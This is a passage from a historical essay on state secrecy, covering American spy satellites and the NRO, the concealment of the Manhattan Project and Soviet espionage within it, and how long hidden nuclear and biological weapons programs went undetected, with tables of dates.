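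One of the CIA's sources had obtained Vysotskiy's article, and by September 1962 the agency was circulating a translation marked for several intelligence offices. From then on, American officials had good reason to believe that the cover story was no longer fooling the Soviet military, but they did not admit to photographing the Soviet Union from space for another sixteen years.

### Why Kennedy made the satellites more secret

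President John F. Kennedy had just extended the secrecy. In early 1961 his administration sharply cut the information it released about SAMOS, and in March 1962 the Pentagon classified the details of all its military space programs. Officials reasoned that keeping only a few launches secret would show the Soviets which ones mattered.

Kennedy and his advisers kept the satellites secret to avoid publicly challenging Khrushchev. After the U-2 affair, they feared he would feel compelled to attack any satellite that Washington openly called a spy. An American intelligence estimate of August 1960 had concluded that acknowledging the satellites would force a Soviet response. A year before that estimate, Richard Leghorn, whose company built CORONA's camera, had argued for openness because he thought secrecy made the satellites look like espionage and so left them more vulnerable to political attack.

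Soviet protests faded in the 1960s, but that is weak evidence that American silence worked, because the Soviets had launched reconnaissance satellites of their own and so had little reason to call the practice illegal. In July 1963 the CIA's director, John McCone, told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that the agency had "good reproductions" of the Soviet photographs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *In 1963, CIA Said It Had Copies of Soviet Spysat Images*. By June 1964 Khrushchev was talking about reconnaissance satellites, and American officials were studying his remarks.

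The secrecy also hindered the Americans who used the pictures. In January 1962 a Pentagon official at the center that interpreted them complained that other organizations, such as the Strategic Air Command, could not learn about a new CORONA camera and so could not prepare to use its images before receiving them. He wrote that national security had "already suffered materially for the sake of a very questionable security requirement".

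### The admission of 1978

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements limiting nuclear missiles. Each side planned to check the other's compliance by satellite, but the texts mentioned only "national technical means of verification". Members of Congress and the public wanted to know how the government would catch a Soviet violation, but officials could not legally tell them.

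Defense Secretary Melvin Laird recommended admitting that the satellites existed, which he called "widely known". Kissinger refused, according to memos cited in *Declassifying the “Fact of” Satellite Reconnaissance* (Richelson 2007). The government reconsidered in 1974, 1976 and 1977, and each time kept the satellites officially secret. In 1974 CIA director Colby favored an admission because officials answering questions about the treaty had to either break the rules or seem evasive. Defense Secretary Schlesinger opposed it. Seven months later the two men switched positions over Azorian. Colby seems to have judged each case by the effect an admission would have abroad, and by 1974 the Soviets had tolerated the satellites for years.

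In a speech at the Kennedy Space Center on 1 October 1978, almost 21 years after CORONA began, Carter admitted that the United States had reconnaissance satellites. He wanted public support for a second arms treaty. The State Department surveyed the reaction two weeks later and found that the harm some officials had predicted had not occurred. The CIA agreed in November, but added that the admission had not eased public worries about Soviet cheating.

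The outcome of the 1978 admission is weak evidence that the earlier refusals were mistaken. By then the United States and the Soviet Union had depended on reconnaissance satellites for well over a decade. An admission in 1962, two years after the U-2 crisis, might have gone badly.

### The KH-11 and its manual

Carter made the announcement while prosecutors were preparing to try William Kampiles, a former CIA employee. Kampiles had sold the KH-11 satellite's manual to Soviet intelligence in 1978, less than two years after the first KH-11 went into orbit in December 1976. The CIA director, Stansfield Turner, worried that declassifying the satellites just before the trial could damage the prosecution, but the Justice Department disagreed. A court convicted Kampiles in November 1978.

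Soviet radar could track the KH-11 and predict when it would pass overhead, but an orbit does not show what a satellite is for. Years earlier, American analysts had judged in the State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate* that it would be "quite difficult to identify the function of a new satellite". CORONA and its successors had dropped film capsules, which Soviet analysts could look for. The KH-11 dropped nothing and sent its pictures to the ground by radio almost as soon as it took them.

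By most accounts, Soviet analysts had therefore not recognized the KH-11 as a camera satellite, and Soviet units did not always hide their equipment when one passed over. The manual corrected that mistake and described the satellite's performance and limits, which the Soviets could have used to decide what to hide and when. Historians have little public evidence of how much Soviet behavior changed, so the damage from the sale is hard to judge.

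The KH-11's most important secret lasted less than two years after the satellite began operating. The US government did not admit until June 1987 that any American satellite could deliver photographs in near real time, about nine years after Soviet officials had read the KH-11's manual. Unlike its predecessors, the KH-11 program does not seem to have been generally declassified.

### An agency with a secret name

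On 6 September 1961 the Pentagon and the CIA created the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) to manage their spy planes and satellites together. The office's existence was secret. Its name first appeared in the *New York Times* on 22 January 1971, so briefly that no other newspaper followed it up. In 1973 a congressional report mentioned the office by mistake, and the *Washington Post* published a long article on it that December.

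For several years after that, the Pentagon confirmed the office's existence to any reporter who asked, but insisted that this was not an official declassification. Carter's 1978 speech did not change this. Three days before it, the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) reminded its staff in a memo, *Declassification of "Fact Of" Photographic Satellite Reconnaissance* (1978), that the NRO was "still not officially admissible". In 1980 a consultant sent the NRO a paper on options for declassifying its name. A senior NRO official apparently circled the sentence about the Pentagon confirming the office's existence, and the Pentagon later stopped confirming it.

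As CIA director, Turner concluded in 1979 that the NRO's name did not meet the legal test for classification, but the Carter administration ended before he could change the rule. When he wrote about the NRO in *Foreign Affairs* in 1991, he had to invent a name for it. The Pentagon acknowledged the NRO on 18 September 1992, after pressure from the Senate intelligence committee and a recommendation from an outside panel. That was 31 years after its founding and almost 19 years after the *Post* article. The NRO's director still told employees to keep their own link to the office secret for the time being.

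### Why official silence lasted so long

Diplomacy best explains the secrecy of the early years. Kennedy did not want to put the Soviets under pressure to respond, and Colby later made the same argument about Azorian. In 1995, officials still worried about how Australia, Britain and Germany would react if Washington admitted to having signals intelligence satellites, which intercept radio and radar transmissions, because those countries hosted ground stations for them. Washington admitted to the satellites in 1996.

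Officials kept the satellites' methods secret for longer than their existence, and had a better case for doing so. They distinguished the "fact of" satellite reconnaissance from "facts about" it, such as how sharp the pictures were. CIA's *Public Acknowledgement of the 'Fact of' Photoreconnaissance Satellites*, written in 1978, promises staff guidance on the "paradox" of admitting to the satellites while keeping nearly everything about them classified. Richard Helms, CIA director in the early 1970s, had feared a "slippery slope" from harmless disclosures to damaging ones. The KH-11 case partly supports him, since an adversary who knew that spy satellites existed could still learn a good deal from a manual.

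Others thought a limited admission would protect methods better. In 1967 an official, probably from the CIA, suggested admitting that the United States could see objects three to ten feet across and implying that it needed nothing better. Civilian agencies could then have used the pictures, and the sharper systems would have stayed hidden.

The government declassified CORONA in 1995, 37 years after the program began. An April 1995 article in the journal of ASPRS, a professional society for aerial mapping, credited the satellites with ending fears of a Soviet lead in missiles. CORONA's later images had a resolution of about two meters, within the range Vysotskiy had published in 1961.

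GAMBIT, which took close-up pictures of chosen targets, and HEXAGON, which searched wide areas, stayed classified until 17 September 2011. Eisenhower approved GAMBIT in 1960, and HEXAGON first flew in 1971. The last HEXAGON launch was in 1986, a decade after the KH-11 first flew. Phil Presser, who helped develop HEXAGON's camera, could not talk publicly about his life's work until 2011, according to Fox News' *Declassified satellites offer glimpse at Cold War spying*.

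Concern for protecting intelligence methods cannot explain all of that delay. In March 1997, NRO deputy director Keith Hall proposed announcing the release of both programs that October. The announcement came fourteen years later, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Some Historical Intelligence Satellite Imagery Declassified*. Officials had already judged that most of the material could be released safely, so much of the delay looks like habit.

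In a November 1961 memo, a CIA security officer opposed a State Department official's proposal to show the Soviets some American intelligence, including a CORONA photograph. The officer predicted "grievous damage to our collection efforts", but Richelson found that he supported this only by listing the great lengths to which the agency had already gone to keep the program secret. By that reasoning, the more an agency has done to protect a secret, the harder it becomes to disclose.

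The NRO is still declassifying its old satellites. On 28 January 2026 it declassified JUMPSEAT, a series of signals intelligence satellites that it had retired in 2006 (National Reconnaissance Office, 2026). The first was launched in 1971. The release is only partial. The NRO's director, Christopher Scolese, judged that it posed little risk to "current and future satellite systems", according to Scientific American's *U.S. quietly declassifies cold war–era ‘JUMPSEAT’ surveillance satellites*.

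| Program and start | What ended, and for whom | Date | Years from start |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-2 (November 1954) | Soviet radar tracking and private protest | 10 July 1956 | 1.6 |
| U-2 | Public exposure and official admission | May 1960 | 5.5 |
| A-12 (1959) | Announcement of a sister aircraft as the "A-11" | 29 February 1964 | 4 to 5 |
| A-12 | Official acknowledgement | By September 2007 | 48 at most |
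| CORONA (7 February 1958) | Soviet suspicion of Discoverer | 6 October 1959 | 1.7 |
| CORONA | Soviet knowledge of the returned film | 29 December 1961 | 3.9 |
| CORONA | First official admission of photographic satellites | 1 October 1978 | 20.6 |
| CORONA | Declassification of the program | 1995 | About 37 |
| GAMBIT (1960) | Declassification of the program | 17 September 2011 | About 51 |
| NRO (6 September 1961) | First mention in the press | 22 January 1971 | 9.4 |
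| NRO | First major article | 9 December 1973 | 12.3 |
| NRO | Official acknowledgement | 18 September 1992 | 31.0 |
| HEXAGON (first launch 1971) | Declassification of the program | 17 September 2011 | At least 40 |
| JUMPSEAT (first launch 1971) | Partial declassification | 28 January 2026 | At least 54 |
| KH-11 (first launch December 1976) | Sale of the manual to Soviet intelligence | 1978 | Less than 2 |
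| KH-11 | Official admission of near-real-time photography | June 1987 | 10.5 |

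## How long was the atomic bomb project hidden, and from whom?

American officials had to hide the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build an atomic bomb, only until they used one, whereas they wanted to hide their spy satellites indefinitely. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*, President Franklin D. Roosevelt authorized the Army to take over the work on 11 March 1942, in a short note to his science administrator, Vannevar Bush, that demanded "absolute secrecy". The government announced the bomb on 6 August 1945, the day an American bomber dropped it on Hiroshima, almost three and a half years after Roosevelt's note.

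Germany and Japan seem to have known almost nothing until then. Soviet intelligence probably knew about Allied work on a bomb before Roosevelt wrote the note.

### Hiding 125,000 workers

The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944, nearly one American in a thousand, according to Wellerstein's *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013). It cost about $2 billion, though Bush had guessed $400 million. Around 80 percent went to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, which produced the uranium and plutonium for the bombs. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, received only 4 percent. The Army therefore had to hide mostly construction and heavy industry.

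The Army could keep Los Alamos almost entirely out of the press, because the site was isolated and its mail was censored. That was impossible at Oak Ridge and Hanford, where the government had taken over large areas of land. The wartime Office of Censorship advised that total silence would attract more attention, so the Army let local newspapers cover matters such as land disputes if they did not reveal the purpose of the sites or connect them to one another.

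Inside the project, General Leslie Groves, who ran it for the Army, let each worker know only what the job required, a policy called compartmentalization. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history, describes how managers divided up blueprints so that no one could work out the whole design from their part, had equipment made in one place and assembled in another, and split orders for raw materials among several suppliers. It also reports that most workers didn't know what their own building produced, and that those at one uranium plant were given a false explanation.

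Groves thought compartmentalization made people more efficient by keeping them on their own tasks. Many scientists disagreed. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, partly because of the policy. Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that the project could have had enough uranium for a bomb eighteen months earlier if scientists had been free to share information. Szilard was one of the policy's harshest critics, so his figure is probably too high. But James Franck, who conceded that the Army had to be strict, also thought the policy had wasted talent and time.

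### What Germany and Japan knew

In 1945 the British held ten German nuclear scientists at Farm Hall, a country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) uses the transcripts to judge what Germany had learned. When the scientists heard about Hiroshima, Werner Heisenberg, the best known of them, at first insisted that the bomb had nothing to do with uranium. Two days earlier Walther Gerlach, an administrator in the German program, had said that all the information they received about enemy uranium research was "absurd".

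The transcripts are imperfect evidence. Only an English translation survives, and the scientists may have suspected that the British were listening. Kurt Diebner, who ran a separate research group, barely spoke. The others recalled a few pieces of intelligence. A contact in Switzerland had told Heisenberg about a new American plant for heavy water, a substance used in some reactors. In 1944, a German official had asked him about a rumored American threat to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden.

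The clearest evidence of German ignorance is a memo that J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, sent to the White House in February 1945. German intelligence had radioed questions to an agent in the United States without realizing that the FBI controlled him. It asked where the Americans made heavy water, how laboratories protected staff from neutrons, and how they coated uranium metal. Someone trying to build a reactor would ask these questions. None concerned uranium enrichment, and the Army's huge reactors at Hanford did not use heavy water.

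German scientists also missed a clue in the scientific journals. British and American physicists had largely stopped publishing on uranium fission in 1940. The Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed the lack of papers in 1942 and concluded that the Americans must have a nuclear program. Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of fission, mentioned it at Farm Hall, after Germany's defeat.

Groves tried to mislead the Germans as well. His biographer Stan Norris, commenting on Wellerstein's article, describes a June 1944 plan to send Berlin a false message through captured German agents. Groves's security staff wanted the message to say that the United States was doing no atomic research. Groves thought a small academic effort would be more believable, so the message named university scientists who had nothing to do with the project. Wellerstein points out that a competent analyst would have wondered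 why the list left out Enrico Fermi, one of the world's leading nuclear physicists.

The evidence on Japan is much thinner. Wellerstein discusses only a Japanese documentary that a reader sent him, and he had not seen the original sources. The documentary apparently claimed that Japanese intelligence had noticed the odd behavior of the bomber unit that would drop the bombs, but had concluded by 1945 that the Americans were not enriching uranium. In March 1945 a Japanese balloon bomb hit a power line and briefly shut down the Hanford reactors, but this was almost certainly chance.

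### What the Soviet Union knew

By most accounts, Soviet intelligence learned of the Allied work in the autumn of 1941, when a British official, usually identified as John Cairncross, passed on a secret British report concluding that a uranium bomb was feasible. Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain and joined its bomb research, also offered information to Soviet intelligence through a German Communist Party leader. He kept spying after Britain sent him to work on the Manhattan Project.

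Soviet spying inside the American laboratories began early too. In October 1942 a Communist Party leader on the West Coast advised a party member at the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley, California, to stay in his job and gather information. American counterintelligence agents had noticed by February 1943. The laboratory fired the suspects, and the Army drafted some of them into harmless posts where it could watch them. In Chicago a Soviet agent who was a trained engineer contacted several employees of the project's laboratory. By the time the FBI discovered him in April 1944, he had sent considerable technical information to the Soviet consulate in New York.

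Counterintelligence agents learned of the spying at Los Alamos only after the war. The spies there included Fuchs and Ted Hall, a 19-year-old physicist who volunteered his help to a Soviet representative in New York in 1944. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an online essay that draws on histories of the period, Soviet spies made up less than 0.1 percent of the project's employees but passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two of them separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb.

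American and British investigators identified Fuchs in 1949 from decrypted Soviet cables, and he confessed. The cables also identified Hall, but he admitted nothing, and the government would not reveal in court that it could read Soviet messages. Hall's spying became public in 1995, 50 years after the United States built the bomb he had helped the Soviet Union copy.

### What the press printed and Congress found out

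In June 1943 Byron Price, who ran the Office of Censorship, asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy or a list of elements that included uranium and plutonium. Compliance was voluntary. Late that year a *Washington Post* columnist wrote about a secret half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington State, and several Tennessee newspapers quoted an official who said Oak Ridge was making a weapon that might end the war. The censors got both stories withdrawn before they spread widely.

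Wellerstein (2013) calls an article in the *Cleveland Press* of 13 March 1944 the worst of the Manhattan Project leaks. John Raper, a columnist back from a vacation in New Mexico, described a guarded "mystery city" at Los Alamos and named J. Robert Oppenheimer as its scientific head. He also reported that no mechanic was allowed to finish a piece of work and that local people had heard huge explosions. His guesses about what the scientists were making included poison gas and a beam that would stop aircraft engines. Groves blocked a follow-up in *Time* and considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he learned that Raper was in his sixties.

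Groves worried most about a radio program on the possibility of an atomic explosion, according to what appears to be a passage from his memoir reprinted in *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source*. The presenter read the script from a small local station, where apparently nobody had checked it against the censorship rules. Smaller breaches were common. Wellerstein told the radio station WQXR that a major newspaper broke the atomic censorship rules every couple of weeks. The president of the University of California, which managed Los Alamos, did not know what the laboratory did, but said in a speech that it was working on a "death ray".

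Congress paid for the project without most members knowing it existed. Bush had warned Roosevelt that defending the budget before a committee would ruin the secrecy, so officials at first drew on the president's discretionary funds and money meant for the Army's engineers. By early 1944 they needed too much to continue that way. On 18 February, Bush, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall, briefed three House leaders, and in June officials briefed four senators. Catie Edmondson, a *New York Times* reporter interviewed in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, found that the leaders then got $800 million through Congress under the heading "expediting production". She also recounts a story from Sam Rayburn, the House speaker, who said he saw one of the briefed congressmen talking to a reporter, guessed the subject and persuaded the reporter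 not to publish.

Other members of Congress could tell that something large was going on. In February 1945 the under secretary of war, Robert Patterson, warned Stimson in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* of "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress (Patterson 1945). He thought gossip was inevitable with 120,000 people at work. Albert Engel, a Michigan congressman who looked for military waste, was threatening to demand an investigation. Patterson told Engel that he did not know what the project was either. Engel agreed not to object on the House floor in return for a promised visit, and in May he and four colleagues spent two days at Oak Ridge. Harry Truman, whose Senate committee had wanted to inspect Hanford, got a full explanation only after he became president in April 1945.

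| Audience | How it learned | Date | Years from 11 March 1942 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet intelligence | British report on a uranium bomb, by most accounts | Autumn 1941 | Before the start |
| Soviet intelligence | First known recruiting in an American laboratory | October 1942 | 0.6 |
| House leaders | Briefing by Stimson, Bush and Marshall | 18 February 1944 | 1.9 |
| *Cleveland Press* readers | Article on Los Alamos, without its purpose | 13 March 1944 | 2.0 |
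| Engel and four colleagues | Visit to Oak Ridge | May 1945 | 3.2 |
| Germany, Japan and the public | Bombing of Hiroshima and official announcement | 6 August 1945 | 3.4 |

### What the counts of leaks and spies measure

The Army's internal history of the project, summarized in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, lists more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorized people, along with about 100 suspected cases of espionage and 200 of sabotage. The National Counterintelligence Center found no confirmed sabotage by enemy agents and no evidence of Axis spying on the project.

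These figures count investigations, so they depend on how hard the Army looked. They also combine very different events. In 1943, for example, several Protestant clergymen in the South preached about the enormous energy in uranium-235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. Most of the other leaks also seem to have been careless talk. The National Counterintelligence Center writes of "about one hundred instances" of espionage, but the Army's history calls them suspected cases, so the figure isn't a count of actual spies.

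More importantly, the figures leave out whatever the investigators missed. Soviet agents had penetrated the project by 1944, yet the Army's history, written that year, claimed that quick action in each espionage case had kept any substantial information from getting out (Aftergood, 2014, *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*). The investigators were reasonably good at finding people who talked too much but poor at finding those who hid what they were doing, so the 1,500 cases are weak evidence of how likely a deliberate leak is to escape notice.

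Groves told Congress after the war that his security staff had concentrated on preventing indiscretions rather than rooting out disloyalty. He had also worried that Congress would cut off the money or investigate the project's leaders. Wellerstein argues that the effort to hide the project from politicians and the public may have drawn attention away from Soviet spies. The FBI and Army intelligence, which were hostile to each other, shared the job of catching those spies. Groves also accepted some known security risks because he needed the people. He cleared Oppenheimer in July 1943 despite Oppenheimer's past communist associations and an investigator's warning.

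### Was it the best-kept secret of the war?

Three days after Hiroshima, the *New York Times* quoted Price, the censorship director, calling the bomb the "best-kept single secret of the war". Wellerstein thinks it was poorly kept, and History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project* summarizes part of his argument. He says it was something of an "open secret" in Washington that the Army was working on a new weapon involving atomic energy. He attributes Germany's ignorance mostly to its weak spy network in the United States, and to luck. An alert enemy could have combined the press stories with the absence of physics papers, as Flerov partly did.

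He is clearly right about the Soviet Union. His argument about Germany is harder to assess, because the clues look more obvious in hindsight. Wartime newspapers were full of rumors about exotic weapons, and he concedes that it would have been very difficult to pick out the true one. Compartmentalization probably helped, since most of the people who talked did not know what they were helping to build. But Germany never searched hard for an American bomb project, so its failure to find one is weak evidence that such a project could stay hidden from a determined rival.

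### How much time did the spies save?

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a copy of the American plutonium bomb, on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. The historian David Holloway, quoted in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, estimates that without espionage the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, which implies that spying saved them two to three years. Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that it saved them any time. He argues that Soviet scientists had to check the stolen data so laboriously that the main benefit was less uncertainty.

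The design was especially useful because the Soviets lacked good uranium ore. The Western Allies had tried to corner the world's supply, and the low-grade ore left to the Soviets made it slow and expensive to separate enough uranium-235 for the simplest type of bomb. They could produce plutonium more easily, but a plutonium bomb needs a much more complicated design, in which explosives squeeze a core from all sides. Soviet officials had reason to fear execution if the first test failed, and having the design from two sources reassured them that it was not an American trick.

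The Soviets also learned from public sources. On 11 August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, a detailed account of how it had made the bomb. Officials hoped that one approved account would stop thousands of former employees from releasing their own. According to Gordin, the Soviets used it as a checklist of problems to solve and as a textbook for their engineers. Hiroshima had also shown that a bomb was possible. Any estimate of how much espionage helped the Soviets has to separate its effect from that of these public disclosures and from the skill of Soviet physicists, who later developed a hydrogen bomb largely by their own route.

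The historians' estimates of the time saved therefore range from none to about three years. A saving of a year or more seems likely, because checking a working design is usually easier than inventing one, but Holloway's figure is a judgment about a program that never happened. Even a short saving may have mattered, since Stalin backed North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 partly because he believed his own bomb would deter the Americans.

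### The Soviet test of 1949

The Soviet government did not announce its test. By the standard account, an American weather plane flying between Japan and Alaska picked up radioactive dust on its filters on 3 September, five days after the explosion. A nuclear explosion produces radioactive isotopes that decay at different known rates, so chemists can use their proportions to date the explosion. Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September.

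American officials knew that the Soviets were trying to build an atomic bomb but misjudged how close they were. In July 1949 the CIA put the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1950 and the most likely date at mid-1953. Officials had counted on the Soviet shortage of good ore, and they did not yet know how much Fuchs and Hall had given away. Without the air samples, they would have had little reason to doubt the 1953 forecast until Stalin chose to reveal the bomb.

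## How long have secret nuclear and biological programs escaped foreign detection?

American analysts knew about the Soviet atomic bomb project before the 1949 test but misjudged its progress. Governments have made that error about other countries many times since. They have also missed programs entirely, which is more serious because a government that knows of a rival's program can press the rival to stop, or bomb the site, even if its forecasts are poor.

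A bomb program is easiest to spot while it produces explosive material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, because that work needs large plants or gives off traces that outsiders can detect. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) points out that the final step, turning the material into a weapon, can take place in a small laboratory. Most secret bomb programs have therefore come to light through a reactor or an enrichment plant.

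### Two hidden reactors

In October 1957 France agreed to help Israel build a reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert, and construction began within months. By most accounts, American U-2 planes photographed the site in 1958, but analysts did not identify it. An Israeli official told American diplomats who asked that it was a textile plant. In late 1960 an American nuclear scientist, Henry Gomberg, reported his suspicions after visiting Israel. American intelligence agencies concluded that December that Israel was building a reactor, and newspapers published the story within days. On 21 December Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion told parliament that the reactor was for peaceful research.

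Israel's nuclear site at Dimona stayed secret for about three years, but its purpose stayed hidden for much longer. American scientists visited several times in the 1960s but never found the underground plant where Israel extracted plutonium. A former technician, Mordechai Vanunu, described that plant to the *Sunday Times* in 1986. Israel has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons.

Syria began building a reactor at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates, in about 2001, with North Korean help. It hid the reactor inside a plain square building with little visible security. American analysts had noticed the building in satellite images by about 2006 but could not tell what it was for. In the spring of 2007 Israeli intelligence obtained photographs taken inside it, and on 6 September Israeli jets destroyed it. The political scientist Vipin Narang says in MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear* that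 Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, "came within weeks of the finish line" and that nobody had expected him to put a North Korean reactor above ground.

Overhead cameras had photographed both reactors long before anyone understood what they were. In each case, it took someone with inside access, or pictures from such a person, to explain the images.

### Enrichment in Iraq, Iran and North Korea

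Iraq, Iran and North Korea had all joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. They also had to declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the declarations.

Iraq turned to secret enrichment in about 1982, the year after Israel bombed its main reactor. It put most of its effort into calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes with large magnets. The United States had used them in the Manhattan Project and then largely abandoned them as inefficient. In the late 1980s Western agencies followed Iraq's purchases of parts for centrifuges, which separate isotopes by spinning uranium gas, but they seem to have missed the calutrons. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), some of the secret work took place next door to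 buildings the IAEA was inspecting.

Iraq's secret nuclear program was exposed because Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. A defector described the calutrons, and in June 1991 IAEA inspectors, now with much wider powers, photographed trucks carrying the parts away. Iraq admitted to the program in July, after hiding it for about nine years. Without the war it would probably have stayed secret for longer, so those nine years are a poor measure of how good foreign agencies were at finding it.

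Iran began working on centrifuges in 1985 and later bought designs and parts from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan. Around 2000 it started building an underground plant at Natanz. An exiled opposition group announced the plant's existence in August 2002, and IAEA inspectors saw it in February 2003. The group usually gets credit for exposing the plant, but Baker finds it convincing that American intelligence had already tipped off the IAEA. If so, the United States knew about the plant before the public did, though how long before is unknown.

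Iran began building a second enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom in 2006 or 2007. It told the IAEA about the plant in September 2009, a few days before the American, British and French leaders announced it, and reportedly only after learning that Western agencies had found it. American officials said they had watched the site for several years, which would mean they noticed it almost as soon as the digging started.

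North Korea bought centrifuge technology from Khan in the 1990s. By 2002 American agencies had concluded, partly from its purchases, that it was pursuing enrichment, and Washington said so publicly that October. No outsider is known to have seen a plant until November 2010, when North Korean officials showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall that they said held 2,000 centrifuges. Inspectors had known the building until North Korea expelled them in April 2009, so the centrifuges had been installed there within nineteen months. That is very little time for a first attempt, so North Korea had almost certainly operated centrifuges somewhere else before.

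### South Africa's bomb

South Africa is the usual example of a country that kept a nuclear weapons program secret. According to President F.W. de Klerk, it decided to build a small arsenal in 1974. It finished six weapons, dismantled them, and announced in March 1993 that it had done so. Counting from the decision to official acknowledgement, concealment lasted 19 years.

But other governments had strong suspicions much earlier. In the summer of 1977, a Soviet satellite photographed what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. The Soviets told the United States, American analysts agreed, and the resulting pressure made South Africa abandon the test. In 1981, its foreign minister, Pik Botha, told American leaders that the country had growing nuclear "capacities", according to MIT's article. The United States still had little concrete information. Narang attributes this partly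 to poor American surveillance of the Southern Hemisphere and partly to South Africa's skill at disguising what its enrichment plant could do.

Outsiders discovered South Africa's nuclear weapons program within three years because of its test site, but for 16 more years they could not say with confidence whether the country had a bomb.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union hid a biological weapons program for about as long, and on a far larger scale. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but provides for no inspections. The next year it set up Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business while developing germs for military use. According to Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, Biopreparat employed more than 30,000 people at its peak.

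In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed more than sixty people in Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory and asked Moscow for an explanation in 1980. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some leading American scientists found that plausible. The laboratory belonged to the army, not to Biopreparat, so even tracing the outbreak to it would have revealed a treaty violation but not Biopreparat.

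The proof came from human sources. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the organization. American and British leaders pressed the Soviets privately, and teams from both countries visited several sites in 1991, where their hosts denied any weapons work. Alibek left for the United States in 1992, the same year Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the weapons program had existed.

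Biological work is harder to detect than nuclear work because a plant that grows bacteria for weapons looks much like one that grows them for vaccines. Enriching uranium releases distinctive particles that inspectors can collect on a cloth and trace. In the 1980s foreign agencies had no comparable test for a fermenter.

| Program and start | First foreign suspicion | Confirmation | First public report | What broke the secret | Years from start to confirmation |
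|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimona, Israel (early 1958) | 1958 | December 1960 | December 1960 | Aerial photographs and a visiting scientist | About 3 |
| Biopreparat, Soviet Union (1973) | By 1980 | October 1989 | By 1992 | Defector | About 16 |
| South African bomb (1974) | By August 1977 | March 1993 | August 1977, of the test site | Soviet satellite, then the government itself | About 19 |
| Iraqi enrichment (about 1982) | Late 1980s | June–July 1991 | Summer 1991 | Defector and inspectors after a war | About 9 |
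| North Korean enrichment (1990s) | By 2002 | November 2010 | October 2002 | Procurement trail, then the government itself | More than 10 |
| Natanz, Iran (about 2000) | By August 2002 | February 2003 | August 2002 | Opposition group, perhaps after a foreign agency | 2 to 3 |
| Al Kibar, Syria (about 2001) | By 2006 | Spring 2007 | September 2007 | Photographs from inside | About 6 |
| Fordow, Iran (2006 or 2007) | Before September 2009 | By September 2009 | September 2009 | Western intelligence | 3 at most |

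The start dates are approximate, since outsiders worked out most of them afterward. In the table, foreign governments identified single sites within two to six years of the start of construction, while whole programs went unconfirmed for nine to nineteen years. Iran is in both groups, because Natanz took two or three years to find and the centrifuge program behind it took about seventeen. Part of this gap exists because a program starts years before it needs a large plant. But the gap also means that a country is fairly safe from detection while it researches and buys parts, and that its risk of exposure rises sharply when it starts construction.

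### How often does hiding work?

Narang's *Seeking the Bomb* sorts countries by how they pursued nuclear weapons. "Sprinters" such as the United States and the Soviet Union built them as fast as they could, because nobody could stop them. "Hedgers" such as Japan developed the technology but stopped short of a weapon. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea followed "sheltered pursuit", in which a major power tolerated the program for its own reasons. The rest were "hiders".

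Ten countries tried to build a bomb in secret and only South Africa succeeded, according to Switzer's (2024) review of Narang's *Seeking the Bomb*. This makes hiding look like a poor strategy, but a program can fail for reasons other than exposure. The count also depends on how Narang classifies the cases. Israel deceived the United States about Dimona for years, but Narang classifies its program as sheltered rather than hidden because Washington could have stopped it later and chose not to. If Israel counted as a hider, the record would be two successes in eleven.

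A program that nobody ever found would also be missing from the count. Baker gives two reasons to think there are few such programs. Governments build nuclear weapons largely for deterrence and prestige, and both require other countries to know about the weapons. New leaders tend to reveal their predecessors' secrets, as de Klerk did. Both arguments are stronger for finished arsenals than for programs that a government quietly dropped after a few years.

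Narang expects hiding to become more common, because most of the countries that might now want a bomb are weak enough for others to stop. Shaw (2022) concludes in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy* that governments should prioritize finding hidden programs.

### What the inspectors caught

Baker found that how well verification systems have detected cheating depends on where the cheating took place. No country is known to have tried to divert a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly enough for one bomb, from a plant under the IAEA's standard safeguards. Iraq planned to do so after it invaded Kuwait, but bombing destroyed equipment it needed to make the weapon.

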